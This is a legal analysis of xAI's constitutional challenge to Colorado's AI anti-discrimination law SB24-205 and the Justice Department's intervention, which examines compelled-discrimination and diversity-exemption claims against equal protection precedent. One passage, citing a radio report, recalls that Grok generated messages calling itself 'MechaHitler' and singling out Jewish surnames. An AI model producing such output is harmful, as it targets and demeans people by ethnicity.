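- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules.

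Trump suggested that the task force sue on the grounds that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations, or are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". He did not mention equal protection, which fits only under the last of these.

He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a National AI Legislative Framework, warning that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" (quoted in PPC Land, 2026). Only Congress could give the framework legal force, and it had not done so by April. The Commerce Department had not published its list either. Unless Colorado's legislature acted, a court order was the surest way to stop SB24-205 before June 30.

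### xAI's lawsuit

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in federal court in Colorado on April 9, runs to 75 pages and makes six constitutional claims. A company that challenges a law before anyone enforces it has to show that the law arguably covers what it does. xAI therefore had to argue that its own chatbot, Grok, was a high-risk system.

xAI explained that personnel staff can use Grok to screen and summarize résumés, mortgage brokers can use it to run fraud checks, and doctors can use it to help review medical images. xAI's terms for ordinary users forbid high-stakes automated decisions about people's credit, jobs or housing, but its terms for business customers do not expressly forbid them. The company conceded that it was not a deployer, so it challenged only the duties of developers.

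xAI presented Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and its rivals as politically slanted. It quoted standing instructions that tell Grok to search for sources on all sides of a controversy and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. For contrast it pointed to the same image generator that Trump had cited, which it identified as Google's Gemini. It also described a riddle in which a user needs gas from a station 100 feet away and asks whether to walk or drive. Three rival chatbots answered that the user should walk, and only Grok noticed that the car has to be at the pump. xAI attributed the wrong answers to "some form of eco-bias", though a simple lapse in reasoning would explain them just as well.

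KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), a Colorado public radio report, opens by recalling that in 2025 Grok generated messages calling itself "MechaHitler" and drawing attention to people's Jewish surnames. The episode damages xAI's portrayal of Grok more than it damages the company's legal case, because the First Amendment protects slanted speakers as well as truthful ones.

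xAI's first claim, on free speech, rested on the idea that building a model is a form of expression. xAI argued that it makes editorial choices when it chooses training data, writes instructions and rewards some answers over others. It compared these choices to those of video game designers and social media platforms, whose work the Supreme Court has protected. To reduce the risk of disparate impact, it argued, it would have to reweight its data or add restrictions, which would make Grok express Colorado's views on fairness. It also argued that the law discriminates by subject, because it covers outputs about jobs and loans but not about protein folding, and by viewpoint, because it exempts efforts to increase diversity.

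Colorado could reply that it was regulating decisions about people. A low score that keeps someone from getting a job interview affects her regardless of any idea the score expresses. The statute also excluded obligations that adversely affect freedom of speech. But xAI could point to the law's definition of a substantial factor, which included "any content" that someone uses as a basis for a consequential decision. Under that definition, the law might cover Grok even for drafting interview questions.

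The second claim is that the disclosure duties are compelled speech. Courts are more lenient when a government makes businesses state plain, uncontroversial facts in their advertising. xAI replied that documents about bias testing are not advertisements, and that few subjects are more controversial than what counts as discrimination. It suggested that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results. In March 2026, a federal court had already refused to block a California disclosure law on AI training data while xAI's challenge to it went forward, PPC Land reported.

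**Interstate commerce.** The third and fourth claims concern Colorado's reach beyond its borders. SB24-205 protected Colorado residents without saying that they had to be in Colorado. xAI gave the hypothetical example of a health care company with no presence in the state that uses Grok in a decision about a visiting Coloradan. xAI, a Nevada company with headquarters in California, could then face liability in Colorado for a product it built and sold elsewhere. xAI acknowledged that the Supreme Court does not automatically forbid state laws with effects in other states, and that xAI has many users in Colorado.

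In its fourth claim, xAI asked the court to weigh the law's burden on commerce against its local benefit. It called the benefit speculative because the legislature had made no findings that AI systems discriminate. Elsewhere in the complaint, xAI listed studies of bias in models that evaluate résumés and three lawsuits over allegedly discriminatory algorithms as evidence that the subject is contested. It also argued that existing statutes were enough, although Trump had told federal agencies a year earlier to stop giving priority to the disparate-impact parts of those statutes.

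The fifth claim is that the law was too vague for companies to tell what it required. xAI asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. That question is hard to answer from the law's text. The objection to the "reasonable care" standard is weaker, because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for generations, and the attorney general had the power to clarify the law through rules.

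### The equal protection count

xAI's sixth claim takes up paragraphs 187 to 201 of the complaint and is mostly about the diversity exemption. xAI argued that the law gave it an impermissible choice. It could leave Grok as it was and risk penalties for any disparate impact, or it could build a system to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination and escape that risk. Since the exemption extends to race, xAI argued, it has to survive strict scrutiny.

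It argued that the exemption would fail because Colorado had not identified specific past discrimination to remedy, and the Supreme Court does not accept a general wish to correct society's wrongs as a compelling interest. It added that the exemption covered almost every trait in almost every field and set no point at which diversity would be sufficient. The choice xAI described is somewhat artificial, however, because the exemption applied only to a system offered or used for the "sole purpose" of widening a pool of applicants, customers or participants, which hardly describes a general-purpose chatbot.

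xAI also quoted a part of Governor Polis's 2024 signing letter that helped its case. Polis had written that anti-discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, and that SB24-205 departed from this by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He had asked legislators to reconsider that choice. His letter supports the view that the law covered disparate impact, but he overstated the novelty, since Title VII had covered it for decades.

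xAI argued only briefly in its complaint that a duty to prevent disparate impact itself forces companies to discriminate. The clearest version is in the commerce claim, where xAI warned that developers might overcorrect and produce "the very discrimination SB24-205 purports to address". The United States later made this argument its first claim.

### How the United States joined the case

An outsider who wants to join a lawsuit as a party usually has to convince the judge that it has enough at stake. Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure exempts anyone who has an unconditional right to intervene under a federal statute. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, at 42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2, gives the United States that right when someone else has already sued over a denial of equal protection on account of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The attorney general must certify that the case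 is of general public importance, and the government must apply in time.

xAI's sixth claim met the first condition. It did not matter whether the claim was likely to succeed, only that xAI had made it. Without those fifteen paragraphs, the statute would have given the department no right to enter the case.

According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department moved to intervene on April 24, attaching the Acting Attorney General's certificate and its proposed complaint. Weiser did not oppose the motion, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day in a short text order. He cited the equal protection paragraphs in xAI's complaint and the certificate. He found the motion timely because it came fifteen days after xAI sued, on the day Weiser's first lawyer entered the case, and nearly two months before the scheduling conference. He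 had the clerk add the United States to the case's title and file its complaint as a separate document.

The United States became a party on April 24. According to some later accounts, the department intervened only in May, after first filing a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket contains no such statement.

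Domenico's order decided who could take part in the case but did not address whether SB24-205 was constitutional. Weiser did not concede much by not opposing the intervention. The right to intervene is unconditional, so he could have disputed little beyond the timing and whether the case fit the statute.

This route also explains why the federal complaint is much narrower than xAI's. Section 2000h-2 gives the government a right to intervene in equal protection cases, but not in cases about free speech, vagueness or interstate commerce. The department could have asked for permission to raise such claims, but the judge could have refused. Its complaint does assert that SB24-205 has free speech defects, but both of its counts rest on equal protection. One alleges that the law compels discrimination, and the other that the law authorizes it. Trump had put interstate commerce first among the grounds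 for suing states, but the complaint does not discuss the law's effects on other states, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) observe in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

xAI had asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional on all the grounds it raised, to forbid Weiser permanently from enforcing it against xAI, and to award legal costs. That injunction would have protected one company. Section 2000h-2 entitles the United States to the same relief as if it had brought the case itself, so its arrival raised the prospect of an order that would protect other developers, and deployers too.

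### The public case for intervening

In the Justice Department's announcement, Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal". Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division, instead said that success in the AI race depends on removing barriers to innovation, and that laws like Colorado's endanger national and economic security by forcing models to produce false results. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks likewise objected on X to making models "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios.

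Dhillon's objection to ideology and Shumate's to false results both echo Trump's AI orders. Neither objection by itself describes an equal protection violation, because a state law can slow innovation or make a model less accurate without treating anyone differently by race or sex. The department's two counts required it to prove that SB24-205 led to unequal treatment. The legal theory came from the April 2025 order on disparate impact, which neither official mentioned in the announcement.

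It is unclear what part the AI Litigation Task Force played. Cooper and colleagues note that the announcement does not mention it, but they think the intervention could well be a product of the December order. The Justice Department did not immediately answer when Axios asked whether the case was connected to the Commerce Department's overdue review of state laws.

Weiser's office declined to comment to Axios. In court that day, its lawyers joined xAI in asking for a temporary stay of enforcement.

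## The first claim, that Colorado compels discrimination

Count One, the compelled-discrimination claim, takes up only eight paragraphs of the federal complaint, 46 to 53, and relies on paragraphs 6, 7 and 40 for its account of how SB24-205 would work in practice. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that makes private parties discriminate violates the Equal Protection Clause, just as if it had discriminated itself.
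2. SB24-205 makes companies liable for differences between groups based on "statistics alone", whatever the companies intended.
3. A company's only safe course is to adjust its AI system by race, sex or religion until the differences disappear.
4. Colorado therefore compels companies to discriminate.

The government treats such adjustments as discrimination because some decisions are "zero-sum", a term Chief Justice Roberts used in the Harvard admissions case. An employer that recalibrates a hiring system to pick more people from one group will pick fewer from another. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, reports that the government calls this intentional discrimination against those who lose out. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the complaint's charge that the law "coerces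 deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI".

Colorado has little reason to dispute that a state may not order private discrimination. But SB24-205 imposes a duty of reasonable care and does not order anyone to adjust anything by race, so the United States has to show that the duty amounts to such an order. The United States starts from cases that involved much more explicit laws.

### Laws that ordered segregation

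On August 9, 1960, ten Black boys and girls sat down at the lunch counter of the S. H. Kress store in Greenville, South Carolina. The store welcomed Black customers in every other department. The manager had an employee call the police, turn off the lights and announce that the counter was closed. When the ten stayed in their seats, officers arrested them. A court convicted them of trespassing and sentenced each to a $100 fine or 30 days in jail.

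A Greenville ordinance barred restaurants from serving Black and white people in the same room unless they kept them at least 35 feet apart, gave them separate dishes marked by color, and washed those dishes in separate facilities. The manager explained that serving the group would have violated the ordinance and local custom.

Kress was a private company, so its refusal to serve them did not by itself violate the Equal Protection Clause. But the Supreme Court overturned the convictions in *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963) because the ordinance had left the manager "with no choice of his own". It made no difference that he might have turned the group away even without the ordinance. By the same reasoning, the United States would not have to prove that a company would have behaved differently without Colorado's law.

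The older case is *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), which Justice Scalia cited in his concurrence in the New Haven case. Charles Buchanan agreed to sell a lot in Louisville, Kentucky, to William Warley, the president of the local NAACP chapter. Their contract required Warley to buy only if he could legally live there. White people occupied eight of the ten houses on the block, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, and a city ordinance barred Black people from moving onto mostly white blocks. Warley refused to pay, and Buchanan sued to enforce the sale. He lost in the Kentucky courts, but the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance.

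The ordinance also kept white people from moving onto mostly Black blocks, according to *Buchanan v. Warley* in the online casebook H2O. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down anyway, so Colorado cannot win just by pointing out that SB24-205 protects every race. But the Court described the violation as an invasion of the right to "acquire, enjoy and use property", so *Buchanan* is an awkward precedent for a claim about equal treatment in hiring or lending.

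Both ordinances required specific conduct based on race. To obey, a restaurant in Greenville had to decide who was Black and who was white, and then separate them. A company could obey SB24-205 in many ways without sorting people by race, such as dropping an irrelevant input, proving that a disputed one predicts job performance, or buying a different product. Colorado's law also set no pass rate for any group, while the Greenville ordinance required a fixed result, separation.

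Robinson v. Florida (1964), which the complaint does not cite, is a better precedent for the government. Police arrested eighteen people, Black and white, who had asked for service together at a department store restaurant in Miami. Florida's health regulations required separate toilets wherever a business employed or served Black people, but the state did not forbid mixed restaurants. The U.S. Supreme Court still reversed the convictions, because the regulations discouraged restaurants from serving the two races together and so involved the state in the restaurant's refusal. A state can therefore be responsible for private discrimination even if it only makes discriminating less expensive than not discriminating.

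Even so, Florida's regulation mentioned race and placed a burden on serving Black customers, while SB24-205 placed one on unlawful discrimination of any kind, including against white people. Courts have also continued to look for compulsion. In Scalise v. Boy Scouts of America (2005), a Michigan appeals court cited Peterson and wrote that a state must "effectively coerce" the private party and that merely acquiescing is not enough.

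### White applicants, zip codes and names

In paragraph 51 the United States gives its own example, a hiring tool that disadvantages white applicants by using zip codes and names. The government uses the example to show how the law would force a company to rebalance its results by race.

Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose the Denver logistics company runs such a tool on 1,000 applicants, half of them white, to fill 300 interview slots. The tool picks 24% of the white applicants (120) and 36% of the others (180). The company traces the gap to the two inputs, removes them and ranks everyone again. Now 29% of the white applicants (145) and 31% of the others (155) get interviews.

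Twenty-five people have lost interviews to white applicants. But no one's race affected anyone's score, and the twenty-five had been ahead only because of their names and addresses. The company did have to know or estimate the applicants' race to find the gap, and it changed the tool because of that gap. On Scalia's view, that may be enough to make the change discriminatory. But it is hard to believe that the Constitution protects a tool that marks people down for having names common among white people. An employer that knowingly used such a tool could already be liable for disparate treatment under Title VII.

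Now suppose the company leaves the faulty inputs in place and adds points to every white applicant's score until each group gets 150 interviews. This is racial balancing, which is illegal. Congress has forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race since 1991, and SB24-205's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered "unlawful differential treatment" as well as impact. The zero-sum argument applies equally to both repairs, because both move interviews from one group to another, but only adding points treats otherwise identical applicants differently because of their race.

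The government's example would be stronger with a less obviously bad input. Suppose the tool also counts commuting distance, because the company's records show that people with long commutes quit sooner. Distance tracks race in Denver, so part of the gap remains after the company removes names and zip codes. The company has a real business reason for using distance, but it can't be sure that a court would find its evidence good enough, or that no equally useful measure would produce a smaller gap. Adjusting the results until the groups match would look like the easiest way to avoid the legal risk. If SB24-205 pushes companies toward discrimination, it does so in doubtful cases like this, and how strongly depends on what the company would have to prove.

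### Whether a gap alone would create liability

Colorado's most direct answer is to point to the word "unlawful" in the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination. If that word limits the definition to impacts that other laws already forbid, the company could still defend commuting distance as a business necessity, and the state would need more than "statistics alone". The Justice Department omits the word when it summarizes its claim in its announcement, as Trump did in his December order.

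The government can reply that a company has to decide what is unlawful long before a court does, and that a manager reading the text would not have known a business-necessity defense existed.

The statute was unclear about the defense, but that does not mean there was none. Weiser had not finished writing the rules that could have clarified the statute. A federal judge who doubts that a state law is constitutional will also prefer a reasonable interpretation that avoids the problem, and can ask the Colorado Supreme Court what the statute means.

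The duty of reasonable care is another obstacle for the government, because a careful company could comply even if its outcomes differed between groups. A company that met its other duties would have been presumed careful enough, but Weiser could have rebutted that presumption, and group statistics would have been his obvious evidence. A company with a large gap between groups would therefore have felt some pressure to shrink it, even if it had met those other duties. But to win, Weiser would still have needed to show that the company had failed to take precautions a careful business would take against an unlawful result.

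The remaining claim, that adjusting by race is the only safe course, is wrong for most companies, because rejected applicants could sue them for disparate treatment and Colorado could also treat the adjustment as algorithmic discrimination. Defenders of the law can therefore argue that SB24-205 prohibited the conduct that the United States accuses it of compelling.

The best response to this objection is that a gap would be easier to detect than an illegal adjustment to the model. Weiser could have demanded the company's impact assessment and seen the gap at once, while a rejected applicant would rarely learn how a vendor had tuned its model. A company might therefore think the adjustment less risky than the gap. Scalia made a similar point about employers who design their hiring practices to reach the numbers they want. This prediction about how some companies would behave is plausible,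 but courts disagree about whether such incentives make a law discriminatory.

### The Lutheran Church case

The government's best precedent for treating pressure as compulsion concerns two radio stations that the Lutheran Church-Missouri Synod owned on the campus of a seminary in Clayton, Missouri. One was religious and the other played mostly classical music. When the church applied to renew its licenses in 1989, the NAACP objected that the church had hired too few Black people.

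The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) forbade stations to discriminate in hiring. It required them to recruit from sources likely to refer women and minorities, and to compare their staff with the local labor force. If a station found "underrepresentation", it had to check whether its practices were screening out women or minorities. Under FCC guidelines, a station with eleven or more full-time employees could expect closer scrutiny if minorities' or women's share of its staff was less than half their share of the local workforce.

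The church replied that many of its jobs required knowledge of Lutheran doctrine or classical music. Minorities made up 15.6% of the St. Louis area's population, but the church estimated that minorities with Lutheran training made up only 2% of it, and minorities with classical music training only 0.1%. The 0.1% figure came from surveys of who listened to the classical station, and the NAACP thought the church was repeating a stereotype about Black people.

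An administrative judge at the FCC found no intentional discrimination. In the last two and a half years of the license term, minorities made up 9.1% of the church's full-time hires, above the guideline. The judge still faulted the church for its recruiting and for never formally comparing its staff with the local workforce. He ordered it to file detailed hiring reports every six months. The FCC upheld his findings.

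A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the church in *Lutheran Church-Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998). Judge Laurence Silberman acknowledged that the FCC had no fixed quota and looked at more than numbers. But he wrote that a station would be "flatly imprudent" to ignore any factor that could trigger an intensive review, especially one as conspicuous as its racial makeup. The rules therefore pressured stations to give minorities some preference in hiring. The panel applied strict scrutiny and held that the FCC's goal of diverse programming was not compelling enough to justify the rules.

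In 1998 the FCC and the Justice Department petitioned the judges to reconsider. They called the ruling an "improper exercise of judicial authority" and objected that the panel had struck down a recruitment rule because it "might pressure employers to hire by race". In 2026 the department relied on the same kind of reasoning as the panel.

Silberman's reply is even more useful to the government than his first opinion. When the D.C. Circuit denied the petition in *Lutheran Church-Missouri Synod v. Federal Communications Commission* (1998), he wrote that the strength of a regulation's pressure does not determine whether it classifies people by race, because "it is the fact of encouragement" that counts. He relied on *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), where the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal program that paid contractors a bonus, which they were free to decline, for hiring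 minority-owned subcontractors. He also asked whether anyone would doubt the need for strict scrutiny if the government merely "suggested" a workforce that was 80% white men.

He saw no need for evidence that the church had ever preferred a minority applicant. Courts examine quotas without such evidence, he reasoned, and a challenger who supplied it would risk admitting to a violation of Title VII. If other judges agreed, the United States could challenge SB24-205 without finding a company that had rebalanced its system.

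But Silberman also limited his ruling in ways that help Colorado. He wrote that strict scrutiny was unavoidable because the FCC had imposed numerical norms based on each group's share of the population. Chief Judge Harry Edwards had objected that the panel's reasoning would condemn Title VII too, since an employer whose practices have unequal effects must justify them. The D.C. Circuit answered that Title VII does not encourage racial preferences. The statute expressly disclaims any requirement to grant them, and it compares the people an employer selects with qualified applicants, not with the general population. Silberman would not say the same of the FCC's rules even if the agency added an identical disclaimer, which he called a "covering fiction".

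| | FCC hiring rules | SB24-205 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Comparison of staff with the local labor force | Impact assessment and annual review of the AI system |
| Numerical benchmark | Half of a group's share of the local workforce | None |
| Problem the rules target | "Underrepresentation" and weak recruiting | Unlawful treatment or impact |
| Purpose | Diverse programming | Preventing discrimination |
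| Possible consequences | Reporting orders, fines, loss of a license | Penalties of up to $20,000 per violation |

Like the FCC's rules, SB24-205 involves self-review and creates an incentive to avoid an investigation. But it is closer to Title VII in the features that Silberman found decisive, as long as "unlawful" has its natural meaning. The United States can cite Lutheran Church for the principle that pressure is enough, but it has to explain why its argument doesn't conflict with the panel's own defense of Title VII.

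Four D.C. Circuit judges wanted the full court to rehear the case. Edwards, dissenting from the refusal, wrote that statistics merely help an employer check itself for unintentional discrimination. He compared the rules to a hypothetical law requiring federal employers to think twice before each hiring decision to make sure it was not racist. Such a law would make them conscious of race without classifying anyone. He also thought the numerical guidelines might only help the FCC decide where to use its limited investigative resources.

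Judge David Tatel's dissent is more relevant to Colorado's law. He argued that strict scrutiny applies to unequal treatment, not to awareness of race. The Adarand bonus put minority-owned firms ahead of their competitors, while the FCC's rules gave no applicant an advantage. Stations that hired no minorities had passed review because they recruited widely, and a station that met the guideline could still face sanctions for poor recruiting. Tatel wrote that courts should demand more than "unsupported speculation" about a rule's effects when unequal treatment is far from obvious.

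His dissent is persuasive about the actual incentives, because racial hiring would not have protected a station that neglected its recruiting. The same is partly true of SB24-205. A company that equalized its pass rates but skipped its impact assessment would still have violated the law, and one with a justified gap in pass rates and good records would have had a strong defense. Silberman's view that regulated businesses respond to what regulators notice, even when the formal rules give them no reason to worry, is more convincing.

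### Later decisions on indirect pressure

The D.C. Circuit extended its ruling in 2001, in a case that broadcasters' associations from Maryland, the District of Columbia and Delaware brought against the FCC. The agency's revised rules required some stations to report the race and sex of their job applicants, and the FCC planned to investigate stations that attracted few or no women or minorities. The court found that this pressured stations to recruit by race, even though the rules concerned applicants rather than hires. The case may be the closest match to Colorado's reporting duties, since the FCC's rules and Colorado's law both give a regulator information about groups that it could use to start an investigation.

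Other courts have been more tolerant of efforts to reduce unequal results. In Hayden v. County of Nassau (1999), the Second Circuit considered a police entrance exam on Long Island that the county had designed to reduce its adverse impact on Black candidates, under an agreement with the Justice Department. The court held that the designers had been conscious of race but had not classified anyone by it, since every candidate took the same exam and was scored the same way. On that reasoning, a company that removes names and zip codes from its screener does nothing suspect. The appeals court ruling that upheld the new admissions policy at Thomas Jefferson High School supports the same conclusion.

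None of these decisions binds Judge Domenico, whose Denver court is in the Tenth Circuit. Adarand, the case Silberman relied on, began in the same court, where a Colorado guardrail contractor sued after submitting the lowest bid and losing the job. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Tenth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the bonus in 2000 and held that the program was unconstitutional as it had existed in 1996. The United States can use that ruling to show that a financial incentive can count as a racial classification even when nobody has to accept it.

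But the racial preference in Adarand was written into the program's rules, which presumed that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged and paid contractors to hire firms those members owned. The ruling therefore does not settle whether a law against unjustified disparities, with no preference in its text, becomes a racial classification because some companies might overreact to it.

### Challenging a law before anyone enforces it

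The United States brought a facial challenge to SB24-205, which means it asked for a ruling against the whole law. An as-applied challenge would contest only the law's use in particular circumstances. In United States v. Salerno (1987), the Supreme Court wrote that a facial challenger must normally show that there are no circumstances in which the law would be valid. Judges have reason to be cautious because nobody yet knows how Colorado will enforce the law, the state's courts have had no chance to interpret it, and striking it down would override the choice of elected legislators.

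The standard is easier to meet than it sounds. In Doe v. City of Albuquerque (2012), the Tenth Circuit explained that a court should apply the ordinary constitutional test to the law's terms, not try to imagine a harmless case that would save it. The Greenville ordinance would fail in every application, because every restaurant that obeyed it had to separate people by race. If SB24-205 likewise required companies to treat people differently by race, the government would not need to examine companies one by one.

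In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), a case about police inspections of hotel guest records, the Supreme Court also told judges to focus on the situations in which a law makes a difference. Colorado therefore could not defend SB24-205 by citing an AI system whose results show no gap between groups, because a company using that system would have nothing to correct.

Paragraph 51 creates a problem for the United States because its own example describes a situation in which the law could be valid. The law would require the company to notice that its hiring tool harms white applicants and to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The company could do so by deleting two bad inputs, without giving any applicant credit for race.

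The timing of the lawsuit makes this harder to overcome. When the United States sued, Weiser had never enforced SB24-205, and no court had decided whether he could treat a justified disparity as unlawful. A later case might have shown that he demanded equal pass rates or rejected a company's well-supported business reasons, which would have given the company a much stronger as-applied claim. Before enforcement, the government had to rely on the text and its prediction of how companies would respond.

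Count One is also stronger against some parts of the statute than others. Requiring a company to tell applicants that it uses AI, or to let them correct wrong data, gives it no incentive to balance outcomes by race. Even if the duty to prevent disparate impact were unconstitutional, a judge would have to consider whether these provisions could remain in force without it. The argument is also weaker for characteristics that receive less constitutional protection than race, such as age and disability.

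### The consequences for Title VII and the Fair Housing Act

Title VII and the Fair Housing Act create some of the same incentives as SB24-205, and in one respect stronger ones. The people harmed can sue under both federal statutes, whereas only Colorado's attorney general could have enforced SB24-205. If the risk of having to justify a gap is enough to compel discrimination, an employer facing a class action under Title VII is under more compulsion than a company worried about a state official who called the law "problematic". The argument would apply to the federal statutes even though Congress passed them, because the Fifth Amendment imposes essentially the same equal protection duty on the federal government. The Lutheran Church panel applied that amendment to the FCC.

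Law firms have described the complaint's reach differently. Cooper and colleagues at Jenner & Block present Count One as an attack on disparate-impact liability itself. Barnes & Thornburg emphasizes the forced correction of statistical disparities, and warns that a federal victory could limit the power of states "and even federal agencies" to require demographic balancing in AI systems. Neither firm takes a position on whether the government is right.

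A law that required demographic balancing would face serious constitutional problems, and the United States could defeat it without calling Title VII into question. The United States would argue that Colorado left out the safeguards that Congress wrote into Title VII and that the Supreme Court read into the Fair Housing Act in Inclusive Communities.

That narrower argument works only if SB24-205 punished disparities that those statutes would excuse. If "unlawful" means unlawful under existing law, the Colorado law included those statutes' safeguards as well as their prohibitions. The government would then have to defend the broader theory that any liability for unjustified disparate impact compels discrimination. That theory fits Trump's April 2025 order but is much harder to reconcile with Inclusive Communities, which preserved disparate-impact claims.

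Domenico could not overturn that decision or Griggs. But both interpreted statutes without ruling on an equal protection challenge, so he could accept the government's theory against Colorado and leave higher courts to decide how it affects the federal statutes. Employers and landlords elsewhere would immediately cite his ruling in their own defense.

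## The second claim, that Colorado authorizes discrimination

Count Two, the authorized-discrimination claim, is in paragraphs 54 to 63 of the federal complaint. It challenges a single clause of SB24-205, the diversity exemption, and does not depend on predicting how companies would respond to pressure. A ruling for the government on this claim would not affect disparate-impact liability under Title VII.

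### Widening a pool and choosing from it

The Colorado General Assembly's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded a company's offer, license or use of a high-risk AI system for the "sole purpose" of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool", either to "increase diversity" or to "redress historical discrimination". The clause does not mention choosing among the people in the pool.

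The United States quotes this wording in full in paragraph 21, but leaves out the words about expanding a pool when it argues Count Two. According to the law firm Proskauer (2026), the government objects that companies may "engage in what would otherwise be illegal 'algorithmic discrimination'" if their purpose is to increase diversity. The Justice Department shortened the clause the same way in its announcement, which described a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms". Cooper and colleagues include the missing words in their summary of the claim.

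The omission matters because recruiting more widely is different from favoring some applicants over others. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to the Denver logistics company for 300 interviews. The company has fixed its screener, men and women score equally well, and 30% of each group get an interview. The company wants to interview more women. It could use an AI system to find women with relevant experience and invite them to apply, which brings in 200 more women. Or it could keep the original applicants and add points to the women's scores.

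| | Applicants | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | 800 men, 200 women | 240 | 60 |
| Wider recruiting, same standard for all | 800 men, 400 women | 200 | 100 |
| Points added to women's scores | 800 men, 200 women | 200 | 100 |

With wider recruiting, forty men lose interviews to women who scored higher than they did. Adding points also takes interviews from forty men, but gives them to women who scored lower. The exemption plainly covers the wider recruiting. It does not seem to cover the added points, which Title VII forbids in any case.

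The government can still make a serious argument that the exemption reaches further. The exemption applied only to high-risk systems, which make or substantially influence consequential decisions, and a tool that merely sends invitations might not qualify. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination also covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so the exemption would matter only where a company was otherwise breaking the law. People join an applicant pool before anyone selects them, but they usually become a bank's customers only after the bank approves them, so a bank that relaxed its lending standards for one race could say it was expanding its customer pool.

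The point about customers is the strongest of these. But a court could read "customer pool" to mean potential customers, which fits better with "applicant pool" and avoids the constitutional problem. The other two points show only that the exemption may have been mostly unnecessary, and legislators often write exemptions to remove doubt. They had some reason for doubt here, because a system that decides who hears about a vacancy could affect access to an "employment opportunity", which the law covered. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which later replaced the law, has no diversity exemption but states that advertising and marketing are not consequential decisions.

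### The justification Colorado would need

The government argues that, under the exemption, a company's liability depends on which group its AI system disfavors. A company that disfavors white applicants to increase diversity escapes liability, while one that disfavors Black applicants does not. The government concludes that the exemption has to pass strict scrutiny for race and intermediate scrutiny for sex. xAI had made a similar argument, which JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) summarizes as an objection to a "race-based double standard".

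Colorado can reply that the clause names no group, and that a nursing school using AI to attract more men would also be increasing diversity. This reply is weaker for the words "redress historical discrimination", because whether a company qualifies depends on what happened to a particular group in the past. A judge might therefore see a racial classification in that half of the clause but not in the other.

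If strict scrutiny applies, Colorado would probably lose on race. The leading case on the evidence a government needs to meet that standard is City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co. (1989). Richmond, Virginia, required its main construction contractors to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned businesses. Croson, a plumbing and heating contractor, was the only bidder for a job installing toilets and urinals at the city jail. It said it could not find a suitable minority-owned supplier at a workable price, but the city refused to waive the rule and decided to seek new bids.

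Richmond pointed out that half its residents were Black, while minority-owned firms had received only 0.67% of its main construction contracts over five years. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to justify the city's plan. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the city should have compared the firms it hired with the firms qualified to do the work, not with the general population. Richmond had no direct evidence that anyone in its construction industry had discriminated, and it could not rely on discrimination in American society as a whole. The plan also covered Aleuts and Inuit, though there was no evidence that they had suffered discrimination in Richmond construction.

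SB24-205 had some of the same defects, including the two that xAI had raised: it contained no findings about past discrimination, and its exemption was too broad. The exemption also had no end date, whereas Richmond's plan was due to expire after five years. The government adds that no specific past discrimination in the AI industry supports the exemption. That argument is too narrow, because the relevant history is that of the employers, lenders and landlords who use AI, but the statute did not document that history either.

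A program backed by a better record can survive, at least in the Tenth Circuit, which upheld Denver's program for minority- and women-owned construction firms in Concrete Works of Colorado v. City and County of Denver (2003). The city had commissioned studies of the local market, gathered evidence of lending discrimination, and collected testimony from business owners. The ruling binds Judge Domenico as far as later Supreme Court decisions allow, but it helps Colorado mainly by showing how much evidence the legislature would have had to collect.

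Colorado would have a better chance of defending different treatment based on sex. In United States v. Virginia (1996), the Justice Department successfully challenged the men-only admissions policy of the Virginia Military Institute, a state college. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a state needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification" for treating the sexes differently, and that it must be the state's real reason, not one its lawyers invent during the lawsuit. Virginia claimed that the college added to the diversity of the state's educational system, but the Court found no sign that the state had kept women out for that reason.

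Ginsburg also wrote that a state may classify by sex to compensate women for particular economic disadvantages they have suffered, or to promote equal employment opportunity. An exemption for recruiting women into trades that long excluded them fits that description fairly well. For age and disability, Colorado would need only a rational reason, and federal statutes already protect people unequally on those grounds. In General Dynamics v. Cline (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age discrimination law lets employers favor older workers over younger ones.

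### Whether permission makes the state responsible

These standards apply only if Colorado is responsible for the unequal treatment. Under Count One, the government could at least argue that the state forces companies to discriminate. But no company had to use the diversity exemption, and Colorado offered no money to those that did.

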